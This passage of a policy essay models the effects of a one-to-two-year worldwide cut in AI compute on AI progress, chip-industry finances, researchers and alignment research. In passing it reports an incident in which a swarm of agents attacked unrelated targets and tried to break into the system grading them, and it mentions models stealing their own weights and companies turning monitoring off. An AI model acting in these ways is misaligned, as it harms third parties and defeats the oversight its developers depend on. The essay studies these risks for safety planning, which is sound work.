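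The effect has the same direction in an older model, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023), which treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and assumes that explosive progress begins at a fixed total. A developer that reaches this total with less software progress must have spent more or used better hardware, so it has more easy software gains left and more chips to find them with. By this logic, a pause in software is riskier than a cut in hardware. In one run, using up the room for extra investment three times as fast roughly doubled the maximum speed of the explosion. Many of the inputs are arbitrary, so only the direction of the effect means much.

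Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that overhang is not a reason for developers to hurry to use every available chip, because using them all wouldn't keep progress gradual. They make this case in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might still discover algorithms that let thousands of smarter AIs run on the same machines. Training also creates its own overhang, because the chips that trained a model can run a great many copies of it once training ends. They add that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more hardware.

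That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a sudden restart is harmless. Governments could act on both points by cutting compute and ending the cut carefully.

### Restoring compute gradually

Catch-up growth is rapid only if compute returns all at once. AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling on compute gradually instead of removing it on a set date. The worked example gives a rough schedule that would keep progress from exceeding its normal pace after a two-year cut. Governments could restore compute to 37 percent of its old level on the first day, half after about six months, three quarters after a year and a half, and 90 percent after two years and eight months.

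Progress would then run at its ordinary rate throughout, and none of the delay of nineteen and a half months would be recovered. Gradual restoration would remove the burst of catch-up growth and add about five months to the lasting delay. But compute would stay restricted for well over four years in total, and customers and researchers outside AI companies would also have less of it. Buterin's lock could provide a crude version of this gradual restoration if the three bodies signed for two weeks in every five at first, and then for every other week.

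A fixed timetable would go wrong if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected. AI Futures Project proposes that governments measure what frontier models can do and adjust the limits on research compute accordingly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) proposes a hard cap on a company's research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs, all adjustable as evidence comes in. The aim is to move slowly through the most dangerous range of capabilities. A blunt pause might stop progress too early and then let developers move through that range quickly once it ended.

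Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), also warns against imagining a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would keep restraints in place at every new level of capability and let developers advance when they met the safety standard for the next one. On this view, a one-to-two-year cut is useful mainly as a way into a longer system of control, and without such a system the end of the cut would be its most dangerous part.

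*AI breakout time* (2026) proposes a different target, modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. Limits on chips and models would together ensure that a well-resourced team breaking the rules would need two to three years to develop gravely dangerous AI. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the authorities would tighten the limits. The proposal includes destroying the weights of the most capable models, because each better model makes the next one faster to develop. A compute cut alone would leave those models intact, so a developer that got its chips back would start from the best model in existence.

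### A short cut and a lasting one

A lasting limit on compute avoids the restart and can gain far more time. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a version of the plan that holds back compute more than algorithms, which would answer the dry-tinder objection and be "more enforceable". One participant in the discussion of Plan A guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

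The guess comes without a calculation. In the growth models, for a sixfold slowdown to cause a delay of 15 to 30 years, dangerous AI would have to be three to six years away at the normal pace of progress when the limit begins. If it were only one year away, as some forecasts from late 2026 suggest, a permanent tenfold cut would delay it by about five years. Harsher limits would delay it longer.

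In a forum user's rough model of attacks on the AI supply chain, the delay also depends on timing. A lasting 90 percent loss of the leading developer's present and future compute delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years if the loss came early, and by six months if it came just before the superintelligent system would have finished training.

Better algorithms would also weaken a lasting limit on compute. Carlsmith calculates that if software efficiency kept doubling every eight months, someone with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to reach the point where the leader had stopped, and someone with a hundredth would take about four and a half. If the chip shortage slowed research 2.5-fold, someone with a tenth would take about five and a half years. Even then, the limits would have to become stricter over time. Carlsmith thinks compute controls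 could hold for a few years and perhaps decently longer, but doubts that they could hold for decades.

Agreements can also collapse. In a reply collected with *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team behind the plan estimated about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or become seriously degraded before 2040, and about a 10 percent chance that a secret project would produce an AI better than top human experts by then without detection. These estimates are for Plan A, which lets compute grow. A lasting limit on hardware might be just as likely to fail, but anyone who broke it would have to build the chips before using them. If production continued during a two-year cut, the chips would already exist when it ended and would only need to be plugged in.

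## Industry records: investment, talent and chip supply during a cut

After a two-year cut, the lasting delay is about ten months if factories keep expanding and owners store the new chips, and about a year and a half if production stops. Chipmakers, cloud companies and their lenders would decide which happens. Their existing multi-year contracts and the record of earlier slumps give some idea of what they would do.

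### From customers' payments to chip orders

AI companies pay for compute with money from customers and investors. The cloud companies that own most of the chips use that money to repay loans and order more chips. A cut would interrupt these payments, but many of the obligations would remain.

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An amendment a week later put the total at $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

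Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the payment schedule from the earlier filing. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The first year's payments equal a full year of revenue at the current rate, and later payments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If its revenue during a cut covered only its other costs, these funds would pay for about 20 months of the commitments.

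Some commitments are easier to end than others. Agreements worth $213.8 billion can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as the supplier's ability to raise money, but they account for only $4.3 billion of the first year's payments. Anthropic must also pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, with some contractual exceptions. A government order to switch off the chips might well count as an exception, in which case Google and Amazon would bear the loss. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX would be much easier to end. It is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026).

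The companies also finance one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, and that Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. A fall in Anthropic's value would hurt Amazon as both an investor and a supplier.

The smaller owners of chips are heavily in debt and would struggle to repay their loans if nine tenths of their chips stopped working. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) describes a company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design those chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed tens of billions of dollars, expecting demand to keep growing very fast. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026)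 links the fall in their shares to rising interest rates and to signs that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely grew between July and September.

Almost all of this money eventually reaches a few chipmakers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 93 percent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre products, and their other businesses could pay for chips during a cut. The remaining $47.5 billion came from AI cloud companies and from industrial and other business customers, a group that includes the heavily indebted borrowers.

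Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At its current margins, Nvidia spends about $29 billion a quarter to make what it sells, so these commitments equal more than three years of production costs. If suppliers enforced even half of them, parts would keep arriving throughout a one-year cut and for most of a two-year one. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to keep building chips and to sell them cheaply to anyone willing to store them.

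Nvidia has also made financial commitments to its customers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers after subtracting the supplier commitments. A cut could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales while requiring it to support the buyers who had stopped ordering.

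### What would keep running

Chip design depends mainly on engineers and would probably continue. At its current margins, Nvidia could lose almost 90 percent of its revenue and still cover its operating expenses of $9.2 billion a quarter, though not its commitments to suppliers. New designs would be ready when the cut ended, and each chip made from them would do more work than one in storage.

Fabrication plants, or fabs, print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced fabs make processors for phones and ordinary computers as well as AI chips, so they could use some of the capacity freed by a cut for other customers, but they would have much less reason to expand. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for equipment, and that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years.

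Existing fabs can raise output again much faster than that. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, fabs worldwide ran at less than 60 percent of capacity, and about a year later they were close to 90 percent. They had slowed down but stayed open, which kept their machines working and many of their staff employed.

After fabrication, packaging plants join the processor to stacks of fast memory. AI chips use most of the advanced packaging capacity, so packaging companies would find fewer other customers during a cut than the fabs would. If they dismissed staff or sold equipment, packaging could limit chip supply after the cut, even if wafers were plentiful.

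Memory makers could move some production back to memory for ordinary computers and phones, although the fast memory for AI chips requires extra steps. They have recently relied heavily on one buyer, Nvidia. Memory purchases made up more than half of Nvidia's supply commitments in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had apparently begun to doubt that the company could keep buying on this scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Memory makers that expanded for Nvidia would face serious financial risk if it tried to renegotiate.

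Power stations already under construction would mostly go ahead, because their owners can sell electricity to other customers. Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build. A two-year cut might therefore end with more power available for data centres than the industry would otherwise have had.

Data centres have fewer alternative uses. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary large one takes one to two years to build and the very largest take two to three, though xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. Anthropic alone has agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, according to a company statement published by its investor GIC. Epoch AI considers a one-gigawatt site very large. Owners would probably finish buildings that were nearly complete and postpone those they had not started.

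These construction times mean that much of the damage would appear after the cut. Suppose companies stopped ordering data centres on the first day of a two-year cut and resumed on the last. Sites already under construction would keep opening for a year or two, but then hardly any would open until a year or two after the cut ended. Compute could look plentiful at the restart and then grow unusually slowly. Companies could avoid the gap only by placing orders while most of their chips were still off.

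The same problem gets worse as the industry grows. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold rise in compute adds about a year of lead time, because larger projects depend on slower steps, from buying chips to building power plants and then fabs. On the trend at the time, a developer would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moved the projection to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be smaller. Its figures date from when OpenAI had little more than $15 billion worth of compute, and they leave out the time needed to train new workers, so lead times at today's scale may well be longer.

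### Earlier collapses in demand

The chip industry has lost large parts of its market before. These slumps can end very differently, according to figures from the industry associations SIA and SEMI and the annual accounts of Micron, which makes memory chips, and Corning, which makes optical fibre.

| Slump | Fall in sales | Fall in investment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry after 2000 | 32 percent in 2001 | Equipment purchases down by more than half in two years | Chip sales passed their old peak in 2004, equipment purchases in 2017 |
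| Chip industry in 2009 | 9 percent | Equipment purchases down 46 percent | Both passed their 2008 level in 2010 |
| Micron in 2023 | 49 percent | Capital spending down about 40 percent | Sales passed their 2022 level in 2025 |
| Corning after 2000 | More than half in two years | Capital spending down about 80 percent in 2002 | Sales passed their 2000 level in 2011 |

Investment usually fell by a larger percentage than sales. A manufacturer with idle machines doesn't need new ones, so a small drop in demand can remove most of the reason to expand. In 2009, a 9 percent fall in chip sales almost halved equipment purchases.

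The quick recoveries came when customers still needed the product. In 2009 they had postponed purchases during a financial crisis, and in 2023 they were using up memory they had bought earlier. After 2000, telephone and internet companies had laid far more fibre than they could use, much of it with borrowed money. American carriers roughly halved their capital spending by 2003, and several of the largest went bankrupt. New owners bought the installed fibre cheaply, but manufacturers waited years for demand to return.

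Compute would already be scarce when a cut began. Anthropic pays significantly more for compute at short notice than under its long contracts, which suggests that few owners have any to spare. Customers would still want AI during the cut. In these respects a cut looks more like 2009 than the telecoms bust. But if companies had already ordered more data centres than customers would pay for, a cut could expose the mistake and bankrupt those that had borrowed, and investment might then stay low long after the chips were switched back on.

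Export controls have had a milder effect on investment. In April 2025 the American government began to require a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, yet its total revenue kept growing from quarter to quarter. Its forecast of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no revenue from data-centre compute in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Other customers were waiting for the same production capacity, whereas a worldwide cut would leave no other customers to replace the lost sales.

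The controls raised investment in China. Purchases of chipmaking equipment there rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, as companies stocked up before the rules tightened and built their own factories. Under a compute cut, companies might similarly stockpile if they expected compute to return, and a country might invest in chips without the lock if it expected to be cut off again.

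### Whether researchers would stay

A well-funded company could afford to keep its researchers through a cut, because salaries cost much less than compute. It would also have good reason to keep them, since it would need them when its chips came back. Falling share prices would make this harder, because many employees hold a large part of their wealth in company shares. A smaller developer that ran out of money would lose its whole team.

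The growth model gives a rough estimate of how much departures would add to the delay. With exponents of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour, as before, the lasting delay in the constant-compute example would grow by just over a month if a fifth of researchers left for the two years of the cut. If half of them left, it would grow by about three months, and by more if they never returned. By late 2026 AI agents were also doing a good deal of the research, so losing people would slow progress less and losing chips would slow it more.

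A research field can survive with few people, as neural networks did in the 1990s and 2000s. Many machine-learning researchers then preferred methods such as support vector machines, which worked well on the small datasets and ordinary computers of the time. A small group kept working on neural networks, and from 2004 the Canadian research institute CIFAR supported several of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming chips and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, most of the field had switched to neural networks.

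That history suggests that researchers who lose support mostly move to neighbouring problems they can still work on, and come back quickly when conditions change. The comparison is loose, because neural networks were out of favour for many years, and only partly for lack of compute. Under the cut, by contrast, everyone would know that large-scale training worked. The researchers who stayed would have good reason to look for algorithms that need little compute, and Barnett's catalogue suggests they would find some.

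Researchers also tend to go where the compute is. In North America, the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from about a fifth in 2004 to about 70 percent in 2020. Higher pay explains much of this, but university researchers have long complained that they can't afford frontier experiments. A uniform cut would leave researchers at AI companies with nowhere better to go, which should limit departures. If a military programme kept its chips, it could recruit researchers from the companies that had lost most of theirs.

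Students might react more strongly than established researchers. After the dot-com crash, the number of computer science bachelor's degrees awarded in the United States fell by more than a third between 2004 and 2009 and did not recover until about 2015. Fewer graduates would have little effect on AI progress for several years, and by then AI may be doing most of the research.

No earlier shortage shows how many capabilities researchers would move to AI safety. The work might become more attractive, because safety researchers seem to need less compute. But researchers could move only if there were jobs for them, so companies would have to reassign their staff, as Irving proposes for a company that pauses alone, or governments and foundations would have to pay for many new safety positions quickly.

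### Temporary interruption or lasting slump

In the worked example, software improves tenfold a year and compute grows threefold, so effective compute grows thirtyfold. A developer that misses a year of hardware growth has a third of the chips it would have had, which puts it behind by log 3 / log 30, or 0.32 of a year. Each lost year of hardware growth therefore adds about four months to the lasting delay, on top of the ten months from missed research.

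| What the chip industry does | Growth in compute lost | Lasting delay after a two-year cut |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps expanding and stores the chips | None | 10 months |
| Keeps producing at the same rate but doesn't expand | 11 months | 13 months |
| Stops for two years, then resumes at once | 2 years | 17.5 months |
| Stops for two years and needs another to restart | 3 years | 21 months |
| Suffers a slump that costs five years of growth | 5 years | 29 months |

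In the last row, the delay is longer than the cut because investment stays low after compute returns. The figures for the longer slumps are probably too low, since fewer chips would also mean fewer experiments. But if compute would only have doubled each year without the cut, as Epoch AI's argument about lead times suggests it might, each lost year would add less than three months to the delay.

Even investors who fully trusted the end date might not stockpile chips from the start. A chip bought on the first day of a two-year cut earns nothing for two years and then competes with newer designs. A careful buyer would ask for delivery just before the restart. But factories can't make two years' worth of chips in the final month, so some buyers would have to order early to get any. Nvidia could encourage early orders by lowering prices, since about three quarters of its revenue is gross profit.

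Producers would still remember how much they can lose on unsold stock. When internet companies stopped buying network equipment in 2001, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of parts and products. Memory makers and packaging companies would be especially reluctant to expand for customers who might not come back.

The industry would therefore most likely respond to a two-year cut by postponing most expansion, though existing contracts would keep many factories busy for the first months and companies with strong finances would buy some chips to store. The lasting delay would then be between about 13 and 18 months. Stockpiling is more likely during a one-year cut, since owners would have less time to wait and their chips would age less. By the same calculation, a one-year cut would cause a lasting delay of about five months if the industry kept expanding through the year and nine if it stopped.

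Investment would slump for longer only if investors believed that governments might impose another cut. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei has said Anthropic orders compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring, and plans for growth near the tenth percentile of what it expects. Such planning doesn't allow for anything close to a 90 percent cut. Investors who commit money in stages would also learn very little during a cut about how much a larger data centre could earn.

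The possibility of a second cut may reduce a chip's expected output only modestly. If a chip works for four years and its buyer sees a one-in-four chance of another two-year, 90 percent cut in that time, the buyer would expect to lose about 11 percent of the chip's output. A lower price from Nvidia could make up for that. Lenders would be harder to reassure because they gain nothing extra in good years and could lose most of their money in a bad one. They would probably demand higher interest or a government guarantee.

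Some of this caution could set in before any cut, because buyers of new chips would know what Buterin's lock was for. If they put the chance of a two-year cut during a chip's life at one in ten, they would expect to lose 4.5 percent of its output. That loss is small enough to support Buterin's view that the mere ability to impose a cut would do developers little harm, at least for companies that can build without borrowing.

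## Alignment research: what one to two years might buy

A two-year cut would leave AI about 19.5 months behind schedule on the day it ended, and probably 10 to 18 months behind after developers had made up some of the lost time. The delay would make AI safer only if people used the extra time, and much of the hope rests on alignment research. But alignment researchers would be short of compute too. They run experiments on the same chips as everyone else, rely on the same AI agents, and learn most from the newest models.

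### How much compute safety research uses

Safety research uses a small share of a leading company's compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6 percent of research and development compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers only that week at one company and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety.

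Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 of them for safety. An even 90 percent cut leaves 10 units for research, of which safety gets 0.6. To keep safety research at its old level, the company would have to give it 60 percent of the remaining research compute. Capability research would then shrink from 94 units to 4.

Some safety research would lose little from a cut. Theorists who study what it would mean for an AI to share human goals need almost no chips, and people who design evaluations need only enough to try them out. Much interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, uses small models that anyone can download. A leading company would still have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so these projects would run short of researchers before compute.

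Other alignment research needs much more compute. To find out whether a training method makes a frontier model more honest, researchers have to train a frontier model with it. They also build "model organisms", which are models given a deliberate flaw such as a hidden goal, and some flaws may appear only in very capable systems. Studying how thousands of agents behave together requires running all of them.

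The alignment research that uses the most compute may also be the most important. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment will take more than one clever idea, and that researchers need ways to turn more compute into models that are more honest, follow people's intentions better and are easier to monitor. If so, a cut would damage alignment research more than its small share of compute suggests.

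Monitoring is a special case because the compute it needs depends on how much AI there is to monitor. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). With a tenth as many agents running, monitoring would need roughly a tenth as much compute. A company very short of chips might still be tempted to switch monitoring off.

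Safety researchers would also lose much of their help from AI. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the same week. A 90 percent cut spread evenly would leave the company with 10 percent of its research compute, which is too little to continue all of that work. Outside researchers would be even worse off, because they would have to rent chips or buy access to models while prices were rising.

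By the time safety researchers understand a model, it is often out of date, and the cut would help with this. In the worked example, the frontier advances by less than five months' worth of progress in two years, so researchers could spend most of that time studying models that were still close to the best.

### Whether safety research would slow less than capability research

Safety depends on how much researchers know when AI reaches a dangerous level. A compute cut would increase that knowledge only if it slowed safety research less than it slowed capability research.

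Suppose a cut lasts D years, slows capability research by a factor of v and slows safety research by a factor of w. Capability researchers do D/v years' worth of normal work during the cut, and safety researchers do D/w. After catch-up growth, capability again depends only on how much capability research people have done. The lasting gain in safety research at any given level of capability is therefore

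D × (1/w − 1/v).

If alignment and capability research slow equally, there is no lasting gain. AI reaches a given level of capability later, but people know no more about making it safe at that point than they would have without the cut. The table uses the earlier example of a two-year cut that slows capability research 2.5-fold.

| Slowdown in safety research | Extra safety research when the cut ends | Extra safety research after catch-up |
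|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 months | 14.5 months |
| 1.7-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5 months | None |
| 5-fold | Less than a month | 5 months less than without the cut |

The only direct evidence about w is the Slack poll of six safety researchers, whose median answer of 60 percent of normal speed means a 1.7-fold slowdown. The five months in the table therefore depend on six answers and on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about how much more compute is needed by capability researchers than by safety researchers. The poll was also taken before agents did much of the work. If agents do most of both safety and capability research, both could slow by a similar amount, and little of the gain would remain.

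Protecting safety research makes a much bigger difference. In the example with 100 units, keeping safety at 6 units leaves 4 for capability research, which slows about 3.5-fold if its elasticity to compute is still 0.4. The lasting gain from a two-year cut rises from 5 months to about 17. A one-year cut with this protection would gain more than eight months, which is more than a two-year cut would gain without it.

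Buterin's lock could not protect compute for safety research, because it would restrict chips regardless of what they were used for. Companies would have to choose to protect it themselves, or governments would have to check how companies used their chips. In Larsen and Dean's example of a limit on use rather than total compute, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, customers get 51 percent, and 29 percent is left for safety and everything else.

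### Gan's model of safety knowledge

The formula counts months of safety research but doesn't estimate how much each month reduces risk. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tries to connect research to risk. Its model covers the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the main scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and the company devotes half of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers.

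Safety knowledge accumulates, and what researchers learn from today's models continues to protect people from later ones. A month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and it has two sources. "State" danger comes from running a model of a given capability, and it adds up with every month the model is in use. "Step" danger comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances and not on how long the advance takes. If F is capability and S is safety knowledge, the danger in a given month is

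(state danger at F + step danger at F × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

H is the total danger over the period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386, so the probability is 75 percent. Three quarters of H comes from the last three months, when AI moves through the upper half of the capability range.

Under the safest rule that Gan studies, the company puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, while capability stands still. It then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. By then compute has quadrupled, so matching the original pace takes an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 2 percent. If safety research is 31 percent less productive than the scenario assumes, the risk is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value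 they would have received over five years.

These percentages depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 75 percent and the 18 months. The group also estimated that having outside assessors cap each company's risk would lower the probability to about 40 percent. Gan represents that system as a one-year pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the model gives the same 40 percent. Nobody has measured this productivity. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

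Learning first is so effective in the model because compute keeps growing and because compute taken from capability research goes to safety. Under a compute cut, usable compute would not keep growing, and the compute taken from capability research would sit idle. Still, the model's assumptions suggest that safety research could continue fairly well during a shortage. Half of ordinary safety learning is assumed to need no dedicated compute, for instance because companies learn by watching models in use, and the other half to grow with the square root of safety's share of compute. If we apply the square root to the amount of compute instead of its share, a tenfold loss leaves learning at 66 percent of its normal speed. That is close to the 60 percent from the Slack poll, though both numbers are guesses.

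In a rough combination of the two calculations, five extra months of safety research would lower the scenario's risk from 75 percent to about 60 percent, and the 17 months gained by protecting safety compute would lower it to just under 30 percent. These figures are illustrative, since they apply the lasting gain from one simple model to the risk in another.

Companies could also do more safety research without delaying AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) considers taking the extra compute from customers and leaving capability research alone. Under a limit on how much customers may lose, this lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk starts lower. On these figures, moving compute to safety does more good than a two-year compute cut that doesn't protect safety research.

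### When waiting adds danger

A delay can increase total risk, because existing models are dangerous too. Gan credits Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) with separating risk that builds up over time (state risk) from risk that comes with progress (step risk). Slowing down means spending longer at each level of capability, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Delay therefore raises total risk unless something else improves enough in the meantime to offset the increase.

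Gan gives a condition for when another month of waiting is worthwhile, similar to one in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger of standing still, the benefit is

m × A − w.

At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, so the first month of waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost three percentage points. Later, the current model is more dangerous and there is less danger ahead to prevent. Waiting stops being worthwhile between month 15 and month 17 of the 18, depending on how much compute goes to safety during the pause.

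A pause can help even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company moves faster afterwards and spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. With no benefit from safety research, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that begins after about month 13 raises it. This relies on the disputed assumption that advancing twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If a sudden jump is worse than that, the faster restart could add risk. Bostrom lists this problem, known as overhang, among the ways a pause can backfire.

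A gradual slowdown has no such benefit if safety research is useless. One rule in the model limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and delays the end of development by a year. In that case, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A compute cut is partly a slowdown of this kind, because developers keep advancing. In the worked example, however, they advance so little that the cut is closer to a pause.

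But the cut has an advantage over Gan's pause because it also shuts down most copies of existing models. If safety research ran at 66 percent of normal speed and state danger fell tenfold along with the number of copies, waiting would stay worthwhile until about month 17.4, compared with about month 15 if running fewer copies made no difference. How much running fewer copies helps depends on the threat, since a large swarm of agents needs many chips but one copy that steals its own weights may need very few.

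Those last few months matter for Buterin's plan, which saves the cut for when near-superintelligent AI shows warning signs. In the scenario, AI covers half of the capability range in three months, so governments that took two months to agree on the signs could miss most of the useful period. Development takes only 18 months in the model, and slower development would leave more time. Gan finds that most comparisons between rules come out the same with a 36-month development period.

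### Studying the right systems

Conversely, a cut could come too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". One example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if the time is used well.

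This is a good reason to expect more from a delay now than in 2023, but we can't infer from it how much more. It also supports having more time without supporting a compute cut in particular. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law to slow it.

One Plan A co-author similarly argues that if the world had slowed AI down for years before anyone invented the transformer, most of the resulting safety research would have been useless for later systems. A premature slowdown could also use up the political will for a later one.

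Gan's model allows for both effects. In one version, half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete over the 18 months, and the most advanced models make safety research three times as productive as the first ones do. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to month 9. But starting at the beginning still lowers the risk from 75 to 30 percent, compared with 27 percent for starting at month 9. Once models are as capable as those at the beginning of the scenario, waiting for better ones to study gains little. The result is not evidence for a pause in 2023, when models were far weaker.

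In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 believes Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 thinks the lead would probably be less than a month. A worldwide compute cut would avoid that problem because competitors would slow down too, so the time available for alignment research would not depend on anyone's lead.

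### How much time alignment needs

Whether one or two years would be enough depends on how hard alignment is and how low people want the risk to be. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI helping in the research.

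Plan A allows about ten years. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies would stop at AI as capable as the best human experts, keep it inside guarded data centres, and use it to work on alignment. Guards and monitoring would make this possible even if the AI was not fully trustworthy, but they would not contain a superintelligence. The article also gives reasons not to wait longer. Agreements break down, China could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade if it secretly kept 1.5 percent of its chips, and better technology might eventually let a university train a dangerous model. The risk from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent would also keep accumulating.

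The plan involves up to tens of billions of researcher-years of AI labour. That would take far more compute than exists now, and a cut would reduce what is available. One of the plan's writers guesses that alignment may need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. Buterin claims that a year in wartime mode can equal a hundred complacent ones. If that were true, two years could provide two hundred years of progress, near the bottom of that range.

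AI agents might make the claim less far-fetched. Redwood Research guessed that automated researchers could work 50 times as fast as people, so each could do a hundred years of thinking in two years. A tenth of the compute could still run thousands of them. But experiments would not run 50 times as fast, and the company would have to trust the agents' alignment research or be able to check it. The cut would also have to come after AI had become capable enough to do this work.

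The same writer estimates the chance of a great future under three policies, assuming the same starting point for each. These estimates are the judgements of one person, who helped write the plan that scores best.

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95 percent |
| Ten years of harsh compute caps, with no exception for safety research | 50 percent |
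| No slowdown | 20 percent |

The writer argues that how much useful safety work people do matters more than how much time they have. A well-run slowdown lets AI advance far enough to help with the research, and keeps researchers studying systems like the ones that will eventually be dangerous. It also lets developers accept a "safety tax", the extra compute needed to make up for using a safer but less efficient method. For example, they could keep models that reason in readable text even if unreadable ones were more efficient. A cap on compute alone makes AI help scarcer and leaves developers less compute to cover the safety tax.

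The 95 percent estimate is conditional on the plan going well, so it leaves out much of the risk that the agreement collapses. The 50 percent estimate is for a scenario much like Buterin's cut, except that it lasts five to ten times as long. There is no estimate for a cut of one or two years, and dividing the 30-point gain by five would be arbitrary, because the first years could be worth more or less than the later ones.

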